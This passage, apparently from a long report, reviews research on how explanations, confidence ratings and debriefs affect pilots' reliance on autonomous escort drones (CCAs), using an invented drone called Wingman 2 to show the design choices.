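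On the test data, 96.84% of the sentences matched their labels exactly. The BLEU-4 score was 0.9836 on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the output also occur in the label:

BLEU-4 = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₃, for example, is the share of three-word runs that match, and BP is a penalty for sentences that are too short.

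Both scores measure agreement with labels that the expert system derived from the flight data. The translation model also uses only the flight data. Neither examines the policy, the trained network that chose the manoeuvres, so two AI pilots that flew identically for five seconds but for different reasons would get the same sentence. The "why" in each sentence is therefore an outside observer's inference, and even a perfect score would not make it faithful to the policy's reasons. The method should work equally well on an enemy aircraft whose software nobody can inspect, which could be useful.

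The 96.84% may also overstate the model's accuracy. The paper describes splitting the data after the rotation and shifting, so altered copies of the same segment may have ended up in both the training and the test data. When the team trained the model on the same amount of data without rotation or shifting, exact matches on the original test set fell to 34.4%. If hand-written rules can already produce the labels, they could presumably produce the cockpit messages too, which would avoid the neural network's error rate of about one in thirty.

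The paper claims that the approach helps build trust between people and AI, but the team did not test this with pilots. Higher trust would not be an improvement anyway if the reasons given were false.

### Language models as explainers

General-purpose language models can write similar sentences without special training, but whether those sentences are true depends a good deal on the information the model receives. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for people who play Minecraft with an AI teammate. At each event, the software saves the active branch of the teammate's decision tree and the option it selected. GPT-4 then answers the player's questions using that log and a description of how the teammate works. The log already contains the selected branch,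 so the language model mainly has to find it and put it into words.

Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately, and they had planned but not yet run their own user study. Lincoln Laboratory has since adapted the idea for the Air Force in ARCADE, an assistant that lets pilots question a CCA's mission data after a flight. In the laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*, the programme's leader names hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, as one obstacle to trust.

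A designer can limit the model's role further. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a language model interprets a drone operator's question about a security alert, selects an established explanation method to run, and summarizes the result. The model could still choose the wrong method or garble the summary. For a short cockpit message, a fixed template filled from the decision record seems safer. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree harder to understand and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

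Language models are also unreliable when they explain their own decisions, which matters if one is choosing the route. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models give unreliable answers when asked what would have changed their decision. Training can help. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) rewarded two small models for disclosing the factors that influenced them. Their scores on a measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, rose from near zero to as high as 0.664 on the kinds of task used in training.

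### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the factor it cites and run the decision again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to language models. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that two misleading names in the code, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

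Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a network's internal activity helped another AI predict the results of such experiments, and none did. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. The team studied language models, and flight software may differ, but the result is a reason not to accept an explanation just because it is based on the network's internal activity.

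To test the explanation for Wingman 2's turn, an engineer loads the same software version and the recorded inputs, then reruns the decision unchanged. The simulated aircraft should turn again. The engineer then lowers the confidence from 82% to 60%. If the explanation is true, the aircraft now stays on its route. Finally, the engineer changes something the explanation didn't mention, such as Wingman 1's position. If that also cancels the turn, the explanation has left out a cause. If the software has a random element, the engineer has to run each test many times and compare how often the aircraft turns.

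The test can mislead when a decision has two sufficient reasons. If the briefed route also crossed newly closed airspace, Wingman 2 would turn even at 60% confidence, and a true explanation would appear false. The engineer would have to remove both reasons together to see the effect of either. Altered inputs also have to be realistic, since a neural network may behave oddly when its inputs contradict one another. Typing in 60% tests only the software that chose the route. To test the whole chain, the engineer has to alter the radar signal and let the classifier produce a new confidence figure.

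Developers have to do all of this in advance, across many recorded and simulated decisions, because it can't be done in the cockpit during the eleven seconds before a turn. They also have to repeat it after each software update, because an update can make a previously faithful explanation false.

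## Choosing how much of the reasoning to show

Wingman 2's decision record holds more than a pilot can read in flight, so a designer has to choose how much of it to display. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from experiments in which software recommends a plan, the participant accepts it or picks an alternative, and the researchers vary how much of the software's reasoning appears beside the recommendation. In most of these experiments, some recommendations are wrong.

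Including wrong recommendations in a study lets researchers measure both correct acceptance and correct rejection. Correct acceptance is the share of good recommendations that people accept, and correct rejection is the share of bad ones that they turn down. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, so if a display raises only correct acceptance, people may just be agreeing more often.

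### Reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants sent a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight, outside information that participants received in messages, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong.

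The simplest display gave only the plan. The next added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a diagram. The fullest also stated what the software was unsure of, for example how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results from which these rates come:

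| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

A participant who accepted every plan without reading it would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 63%. Participants shown only the plan did only slightly better, at about 68%. Showing reasons raised the figure to about 80%, and showing uncertainty raised it to 86%.

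The uncertainty statements hardly changed how often people accepted good plans, but people accepted bad plans much less often with them. A note about fog, for example, gives the reader something specific to doubt. The result is encouraging, but each person saw only three bad plans per display. The displayed reasons were also always accurate, even when the plan was wrong, whereas real software may give inaccurate reasons.

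In a follow-up for a US military project called IMPACT, Stowers and colleagues tested predictions and uncertainty separately. One display gave reasons, another added each plan's predicted success, and a third added which information was uncertain and what assumptions the software used in its place. According to Bhaskara, correct acceptance was highest with the third display, but participants rated it the least usable. The early report gave no statistical tests for either result, so neither is strong evidence. If later work confirmed both, a designer should probably keep the uncertainty information and improve its presentation, since catching bad plans matters more than usability.

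### An extra detail that encouraged complacency

More information did not always help. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army in which participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. Participants also answered messages from their command and watched for threats.

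One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, the map showed events on the convoy's current route but not on the suggested one. People who saw the reason for each suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no reasons. A third group, which also saw the report's age, did not differ significantly from the group without reasons. Wright and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted, and participants, who had no good way to tell, seem to have left the judgement to RoboLeader.

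The third group had only one more short item to read than the second, so the amount of reading probably wasn't the cause. A designer should therefore judge each item by whether the operator can use it. "Site position accurate to 3 km" helps Wingman 2's pilot if the map shows how close the fighter's own route comes to that area. Otherwise, it could be as unhelpful as the hour-old fog.

In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes. Participants rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions whatever it told them, and its reasons made little difference. This was presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. Displaying the report's age was still associated with worse performance and quicker decisions. Results also varied more with individual traits, such as spatial ability and working memory, so a display that suits the average operator may not suit everyone.

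### A single percentage and less checking

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA emergency landing planner with 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flight hours. The pilots played ground operators who had to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. The planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. One display showed only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway. A second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%. A third also explained the figure in terms of the route, approach and landing. Pilots could open the weather reports and airport charts with all three displays.

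Pilots checked those reports or charts in 62–65% of cases when they saw only the recommendation, and in 28–44% with either fuller display (p = 0.015). When an aircraft had a low-risk option, they looked at other airports in 74% of cases with the recommendation alone, 38% with the percentage and 37% with the full reasons. The written reasons barely changed what pilots did beyond the effect of the percentage.

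Pilots followed the planner's recommendation in 73–95% of cases, but it is hard to tell whether they were being efficient or careless. The recommendation was always the best available by the planner's own calculations, so the experiment could not measure whether pilots would correctly reject bad advice. The paper's summary links fuller explanations to more agreement, but its statistical test found no significant effect (p > 0.10).

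Still, when even the best option was risky, the pilots looked at other airports in about three-quarters of cases, whichever display they used. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots accepted the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best airport. One pilot later proposed a better way for the planner to decide, but it already worked in essentially that way. That pilot, at least, had evidently not learned the planner's method from the written reasons.

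Wingman 2's 82% could have a similar effect. A pilot who sees a high figure may stop looking for other evidence, even though the figure comes from the same software that ordered the turn and so is not an independent check on that decision.

### Better acceptance without better rejection

A group at the University of Western Australia has used larger samples and made the software's errors visible. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Symbols on the map marked rain and other conditions that changed those figures. The software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

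For half the missions, the display showed little beyond how much weight the software gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with graphs of its calculations. When the software was wrong, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the mistake appeared in the graphs. A student could catch it by noticing, for example, that a graph left out rain shown on the map. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so finding a mistake wasn't enough reason to reject a plan.

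The fuller display raised correct acceptance considerably (partial η² = 0.34) but did not change correct rejection. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft nevertheless report that it improved students' ability to tell good advice from bad. The two findings are compatible because of how researchers calculate that ability, which they call sensitivity or *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

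*H* is the share of good advice that people accept, *F* is the share of bad advice that they accept, and *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The second measure, *c*, is bias, and a negative value means a lean towards accepting. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 80% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
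| More reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity rises even though people catch no more of the bad advice. If the software is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions also rises, from 75% to 82.5%. Overall accuracy or *d′* alone would therefore not show that the display failed to help people catch the software's errors.

A tendency to accept recommendations isn't always harmful. If Wingman 2's 82% is accurate and the pilot can't check it, overruling the detour makes sense only if a needless detour would be more than 4.6 times as bad as flying past a real missile site (0.82 ÷ 0.18), which is almost certainly not the case. But the same tendency could be disastrous when the recommendation is to fire on a target, because wrongly accepting it could kill friendly troops.

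Earlier experiments give further reason for caution. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite two from their own group in which showing more of the reasoning also made people more inclined to accept advice. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, it made people less likely to reject bad advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each set of missions how reliable the software was. Seeing more of the software's reasoning helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. Highly reliable software may therefore need some other safeguard against its rare mistakes.

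### Confidence ratings, feedback and choice

Showing how confident the software is might prompt people to check its advice. About half of the 131 students also saw a rating of "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these words meant 90% and 60%. On average they did no better than the students who saw no rating, though they did pay attention to it. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, took longer and reported more effort. Each rating appeared in half the missions, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

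Advice with 60% confidence is still right more often than wrong, so rejecting it because of the rating alone would usually be a mistake. An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots responded to ice on their aircraft, had a different result. Pilots who saw the ratings were less likely to follow bad advice, and low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A rating seems most useful when a low value means the advice is probably wrong. In the invented example, Wingman 2 makes this kind of detour only at 70% confidence or more, so the pilot would never see a rating low enough to mean that. The rating would still help the pilot compare detours, but it wouldn't identify the bad ones.

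In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the display told participants to take their time and check the information whenever their trust was too high or too low. These messages did not improve accuracy, but showing more of the reasoning did. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much reasoning to see, but participants were no more accurate than with a fixed setting. A team could still offer the choice for other reasons, such as comfort, but should not expect it to improve decisions.

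### Time, workload and trust

The table shows how showing more of the reasoning affected time, workload and trust.

| Experiment | Decision time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | No increase | No increase | Higher with reasons and uncertainty than with the plan alone |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | No increase | No increase | Lowest with the reason; highest with the report's age added |
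| Sadler and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Lowest with the recommendation alone; highest with full reasons |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | Fell from 57.6 to 53.0 | No change |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | Fell | Fell | Rose |

These results differ from the usual expectation that more information takes longer to absorb. In the Western Australian task, the graphs probably spared students from doing arithmetic in their heads. If so, the students saved time by accepting the software's calculations, which might also explain why they agreed with it more. A display that added reading without replacing any mental work might well slow people down. In one route-planning experiment that Bhaskara describes, people took longer as the display gave them more information.

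The trust ratings are a poor guide to which display is best. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that saw the reason alone accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and trusted RoboLeader least. The differences in trust were small, but choosing the display with the highest rating would have meant choosing the one that brought complacency back. The trust ratings were closer to what a designer should want in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where they didn't change with the amount of reasoning but were higher when the software was more reliable (3.14 against 2.30).

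Showing uncertainty has had mixed effects on trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes two studies in which trust rose as the display showed more information, but did not rise further when it showed uncertainty. This is not a reason to hide uncertainty, since people should trust an uncertain recommendation less than a certain one.

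### Why reasons help

A reason is most useful when the operator has information the software lacks. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the messages contained facts missing from the software's plan. Participants could see from the reasons what the plan depended on, and so whether a message affected it. A pilot who had heard that the missile site was already destroyed could use Wingman 2's reason in the same way.

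The Western Australian errors were harder to catch. The students had no private information, and often had to notice that something was missing from a graph and decide whether it mattered. People generally notice contradictions more easily than omissions, which may be why the students caught no more errors. The pilot would have the same difficulty if Wingman 2's software missed a second radar, because a list of the evidence the software used would look complete to anyone who didn't already know about that radar.

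Operators can also check advice against raw data. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. For several rounds, an aid gave perfect advice on keeping aircraft apart. It then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Half the participants had a side view showing the aircraft's heights, a view that ordinary radar displays lack. That group handled the first bad recommendation much better and also knew more about the traffic.

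The side view showed the part of the situation in which the aid's advice would fail, without explaining how the aid reached that advice. For Wingman 2, operators might spot a mistake more easily from a map showing the estimated area of the radar signal, the missile range and other aircraft's detections than from a longer account of the classifier's reasoning.

Operators must also be willing to examine the reasoning they are shown. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested the extra information with and without a recommendation, and the information was sometimes wrong. With a recommendation, participants made faster and more accurate decisions, but they were worse at telling whether the information was accurate. The extra information significantly improved the accuracy of their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. People scrutinize the evidence more without a recommendation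 but don't necessarily choose better, so removing it is not a simple fix for complacency.

### What the reviews conclude

The reviews are favourable overall, but they draw on few studies. Bhaskara found five in 2017. Participants generally performed better when they could see the software's reasons, but adding predictions or uncertainty improved performance less reliably. Results for trust and usability conflicted. Jessie Chen, who led the paper that proposed the SAT model, co-wrote at least four of the five studies, so they provide little independent evidence about the model.

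Only three of those studies measured how accurately people accepted and rejected advice, and only Mercado's reported correct rejections separately. One study tested situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions. Its participants understood a robot's reasoning and likely next steps best when the display included predictions, and showing uncertainty as well did not improve their understanding further. None of the studies directly tested whether people had formed a better mental model, although transparency is supposed to work by improving that model.

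van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. They found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised the software. Results varied with the task, the type of software and how well the main display incorporated the extra information. van de Merwe and colleagues also make their conclusion conditional on adequate display design, so it doesn't support adding reasons to a cockpit screen in whatever way is easiest.

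*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which pooled the numerical results of separate studies, found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found better situation awareness and significantly more dependence on the automation. As the invented figures above show, greater dependence can raise accuracy when the advice is mostly right, so the large benefit doesn't mean people catch more errors.

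Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was less favourable. It pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten dissimilar studies can easily hide a real one. In this research, "transparency" can mean a reason, a percentage, a graph or a view of raw data, so an average over all of them is little help to someone choosing between them.

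### From students at desks to combat aircrew

The 131 students in Western Australia averaged 20 years old and trained for well under an hour. They had one task and learned after every mission whether they and the software had been right. A combat pilot has years of training and knows far more about radars and missiles, so should find it easier to check a stated reason. But the pilot also has to fly and fight, and may never learn whether a suspected missile site was real.

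Two of these differences have had some testing, in one earlier experiment by the Western Australian group on additional tasks and another on time pressure. In both, showing more reasoning still improved sensitivity, though mainly by raising correct acceptance. That is reassuring about workload, but students doing a second task on a screen face very different conditions from a pilot under fire.

The error rates are a bigger problem. The software was wrong in three out of eight missions in Mercado's experiment and in one out of four in the 2024 experiment. No air force would knowingly field an escort that chose the wrong route that often. People who see an error every few minutes learn to look for errors, while a pilot whose wingman has been right for months will probably stop looking. The air traffic experiment is more realistic in this respect because the first bad advice followed a run of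 perfect advice, but that run lasted only a few rounds.

Experts have taken part in some studies. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite experiments in driving, nuclear power and ship navigation that generally found better performance with more transparency. They add that experts often supervise a system and step in when necessary, whereas the students judged one isolated proposal after another. They also advise care when decisions are urgent. The NASA pilots are the closest match to aircrew here, but there were only 12, they worked on the ground, and the planner gave them no advice that was bad by its own standard. One experiment with Army aviators found the opposite of most of the student experiments.

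The students also decided before anything happened. Wingman 2's pilot could reject the turn only by calling the aircraft back, and it would fly further from the fighter with each second the pilot spent reading. None of the experiments in the table tested that situation. A team designing for it can reasonably start by showing the cause of the turn and its position on the map, then add information about uncertainty where the pilot can act on it. The team should then test the display with pilots who are busy flying, using software that is nearly always right, and count how many of the software's rare mistakes they catch.

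## Choosing when to explain: before, during or after the flight

An explanation that helps a pilot when little is happening can distract the same pilot in combat. In most of the experiments where people made better decisions when they saw more of a system's reasoning, they had little else to do. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested experienced aviators who had four other tasks, and its researchers concluded that the extra information did more harm than good.

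### The Army aviator experiment

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a 2024 review by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, recommended that automation explain its actions clearly, particularly when a task passes between the pilot and the software. The same laboratory then tested that advice on 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, and reported the experiment in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025).

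The aviators handled four tasks at once in a desktop simulation. They put out warning lights within five seconds, retuned radios when they heard their own callsign, held a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and kept the fuel in two draining tanks near a set level. An automated assistant could take over any of these tasks and perform it about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

The assistant used a computer model to estimate the aviator's workload. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the assistant selected the task whose removal would reduce the workload most. When it fell below a lower limit, the assistant selected a task to give back. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the assistant made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

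The "opaque" display showed only the switches. The "transparent" display added a panel with a graph of the estimated workload over the past ten seconds and the next five, the two limits, and settings the aviator could adjust. Every aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations of display and handoff. The simulation sometimes froze so that the aviators could answer questions about what was happening and what would happen next.

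Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35), lowered comprehension and projection (p = 0.005, η² = 0.29), and did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098). They rate the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs as the worst.

### Averages that contradict the summary

The published averages do not fit those conclusions well. The tests for workload and for situation awareness each combined ten measures. Such a test can show that two displays differ, but the individual measures are needed to show which display did better. Under the report's scoring rules, higher is better in the first four rows below. Vogl and colleagues print the first two rows with minus signs added so that a higher number means more workload.

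| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Of the workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed. Projection was also much higher with the transparent display, and only comprehension was lower, as the summary claims.

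A scoring error might explain the conflict over projection. According to the report, the laboratory scored some numerical answers by their distance from the truth, so a high score would mean a poor answer. But the report also says that higher scores are always better. Its concluding section says in one sentence that transparency supports projection and in the next that opacity does. Until the laboratory resolves these contradictions, the workload and projection claims are weak evidence for either side.

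The comprehension result is firmer, and most of the drop occurred with forced handoffs. The type of handoff mattered more than the display. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 when the aviators approved each change and 0.64 when the assistant imposed it. This is unsurprising because one question was about which tasks the assistant had recently been doing, and people tend to remember changes they approved themselves.

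Vogl and colleagues also report more trust with voluntary handoffs (p = 0.002), but this result comes mainly from the aviators looking less at tasks the assistant was doing, and trust ratings barely differed. Looking less is not obviously an improvement, because the assistant's target score was only 80% on most tasks and somebody had to catch its mistakes.

### Explanation or extra reading

Even if the summary is right, the experiment provides little evidence about explanations themselves. The panel gave no reason in words, so an aviator had to notice that a line on a graph had crossed a limit to find out why the assistant had taken over the radio. Vogl and colleagues describe nothing on the panel that explained why the assistant took over the radio but not the fuel.

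The panel also stayed on the screen throughout and did not save the aviators any work. In the Western Australian experiments, by contrast, the extra graphs spared the students mental arithmetic. The Army comparison changed both the information and the amount to look at. An experiment could separate their effects by testing two more displays, one with a panel of the same size but irrelevant content, and one with a short reason, such as "workload high", beside the switch.

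For Wingman 2, the nearest equivalent to the Army panel would be a live graph of the classifier's confidence. A pilot could reasonably do without the graph but still want the suspected missile site marked on the map.

### Explanation on demand

Vogl and colleagues advise designers to use the opaque display by default and to offer transparency in training, in rehearsal, in quieter phases of flight or when the aviator asks for it. They would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, and provide a clear justification and a fast way to take back control. The advice is sensible whatever the averages mean, because putting a graph behind a button has little downside. However, the experiment did not include an on-demand display, so its results are not evidence that one works.

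An operator has to suspect something before asking about it. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, warn that letting users control how much they see may worsen badly calibrated trust. A pilot who trusts Wingman 2 too much will seldom press the button, while one who distrusts it may press the button constantly and neglect the fighter. In the Western Australian experiment, letting participants choose how much reasoning to see did not make them more accurate.

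On-demand explanation therefore works better for details than for new events. Wingman 2's display should show the turn and its cause automatically, then show the evidence if the pilot selects the aircraft. Barber and colleagues describe a system for defending bases against small drones in which an operator could touch a hostile drone on the map, or ask aloud, to learn which actions the rules of engagement allow and which rule forbids the others. Speech leaves the eyes free, but in a fighter it would compete with the radio.

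### Moving explanation out of the busy period

Barber, Joseph Lyons and colleagues would move much of the explaining to before or after the flight, drawing on a 2021 book chapter by the human-automation researcher Christopher Miller. Software can assess a complex situation faster than a person can read about it, so the moment to act may pass before the operator finishes reading. Reading also takes attention away from the task. And people under heavy load remember little of what they read, so they may need the same explanation again the next day.

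Explaining the software before the flight also allows shorter explanations on the display during it. A pilot who knows Wingman 2's rules needs only the words "missile site" to understand its decision.

The argument holds for general facts about the software, such as its goals and limits, which stay the same from hour to hour, but not for facts that arise in flight. A briefing couldn't have included the position of an undiscovered missile site, and a debrief would come too late to keep the fighter away from it. The base-defence system involves both kinds of fact. Its software may sometimes act against a drone without waiting for approval, which can confuse operators who don't know when it is allowed to. Operators could learn those conditions in training, but they need the display to know when the software has just acted.

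The 2022 paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. Six groups would work with the system through training and then through repeated rounds of briefing, mission and debrief. Four groups would each go without the extra explanation in one phase, one would get it in every phase, and one would never get it. Barber and colleagues foresee a difficulty with the mission phase, since the operator needs some of the information that makes a system transparent in order to do the job, and removing it would make the task itself harder. Without results from a test like this, designers have to rely on reasoned judgement to divide explanation among the phases.

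### Training, briefing and flight

Training should explain what the software is for and how it generally decides. Barber and colleagues want it to cover the system's design, purpose and intent as well as "buttonology", meaning which control does what. Wingman 2's pilot should learn the drone's priorities, where its classifier tends to fail and what its confidence figure covers. Instructors could show trainees recorded situations and ask them to predict what the drone will do, since a wrong prediction exposes a faulty mental model before a real flight.

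There is little evidence on which kind of preparation works best. *This Is My Robot*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Yurkovich, 2020), reports an experiment in which 40 people played a computer game and then worked with a real ground robot. Half used the game to learn what the robot could do, and half used it to "train" the robot's behaviour. The people who trained the robot spent significantly longer in the game, but the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how well they performed a second task. Both groups prepared with a game, so the result doesn't show whether a game is better than no preparation.

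The briefing should explain how the software will behave on this mission. Barber and colleagues would include how it approaches the day's tasks, the principles behind its choices and how the surroundings affect both. For the invented flight, the briefing officer could tell the pilot that Wingman 2 will leave its route if it is at least 70% confident that it has detected a missile site and the detour would take no more than five minutes. The pilot also needs to know about any airports along the route whose radars the classifier might misidentify, and any changes to the software since the last flight.

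A commander can also use the briefing to make decisions that will come up too quickly for anyone to approve in flight. The pilot then knows what the drone may do alone, and a commander who dislikes the five-minute limit can change it while there is time to think about the effects.

In flight, the display should show only information that is new and could change the operator's next action, unless the operator asks for more. Less urgent messages could wait for a lull, if the software could detect one. The Army experiment did not have to detect lulls because its workload model took the next five seconds of events from the scenario file. Real missions have no such file, and Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that bodily signals of workload are noisy and differ between people. Simpler cues, such as whether the pilot is talking on the radio or turning hard, would probably be more dependable. A button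 to hold non-urgent messages would also help.

### Debriefing the software's decisions

After landing, the pilot has time to review the whole decision chain, including the options Wingman 2 rejected. By then, intelligence staff may also know whether the missile site was real. The aim is to correct the pilot's mental model before the next flight, and a replay and a log alone are not enough to do that.

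The US Army devised the after-action review to examine human decisions in training. A facilitator takes a team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. A group at Oregon State University adapted the method into the After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). Mai, Khanna and colleagues argued in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* that without a set process, people may judge the same AI very differently just because they assessed it in different ways. AAR/AI has seven steps, and the middle four repeat for every decision under review. The right-hand column applies the steps to Wingman 2, with more invented details.

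| Step | Who does it | In Wingman 2's debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Define the domain | Facilitator | An escort mission near enemy air defences |
| Explain the AI's objective | Facilitator | To protect the fighter while avoiding suspected missile sites |
| Review what was supposed to happen | Facilitator | Wingman 2 stays on the briefed route |
| Identify what happened | Pilot | It left at 14:07:32 and rejoined at 14:21:40, four minutes late |
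| Describe why | Pilot | Its confidence was above 70%, and circling would have taken too long |
| Record the lesson from this decision | Pilot | Expect a detour whenever both limits allow one |
| Record the lessons from all the decisions | Pilot | Two of the day's three detours avoided civilian radars, so check the next one near an airport |

The pilot does much of the explaining in this process. A pilot who only reads that Wingman 2 avoided a missile site may accept it without further thought, but one who has to explain why will probably discover what they have misunderstood.

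In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), the Oregon State group tested the process on people who knew strategy games. The participants watched an AI play a version of StarCraft II and looked for faults in its reasoning. In each game, the AI made up to 40 rounds of decisions about which troops and buildings to buy. Everyone could see the game and a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, but only some used the seven-step process.

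Participants who used AAR/AI found significantly more faults and located them more precisely. They did better on every fault and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given fault as participants who didn't use it. Since both groups had the same explanations, the difference came from the AAR/AI process. An air force could therefore buy software that provides good explanations and still get little from it if it runs haphazard debriefs.

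The game AI was unusually easy to inspect because it planned by searching through possible moves, and participants could look at that search. A neural network that turned radar signals directly into steering commands would have no such search to inspect. The experiment also measured how well people found faults, and finding more faults doesn't guarantee that a pilot will rely on the system more wisely on the next flight.

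In two earlier studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants considered the AI from a wide range of perspectives and said the process helped them think logically about it. Some used explanations of the AI's predictions to show that those predictions were wrong. A crew could do the same by comparing the delay and fuel use that Wingman 2 predicted for the detour with the actual figures.

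A squadron won't have time to review every decision and will be tempted to review only those that ended badly. It would then miss sensible turns made for bad reasons. When several drones have each made dozens of choices, a crew may also blame a poor result on the wrong choice. Including a few randomly chosen decisions in the review would help with both problems.

### Simulators and exercises

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has argued that trust in CCAs should come from practice. At a Mitchell Institute discussion on 16 July 2026, he recommended simulations and training exercises as the next step. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

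Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported in September that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said officials would watch how the aviators respond as well as how the drones perform (*Coming Soon*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Practice alone may not be enough. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting airmen comfortable with AI agents will also take new doctrine and permissions.

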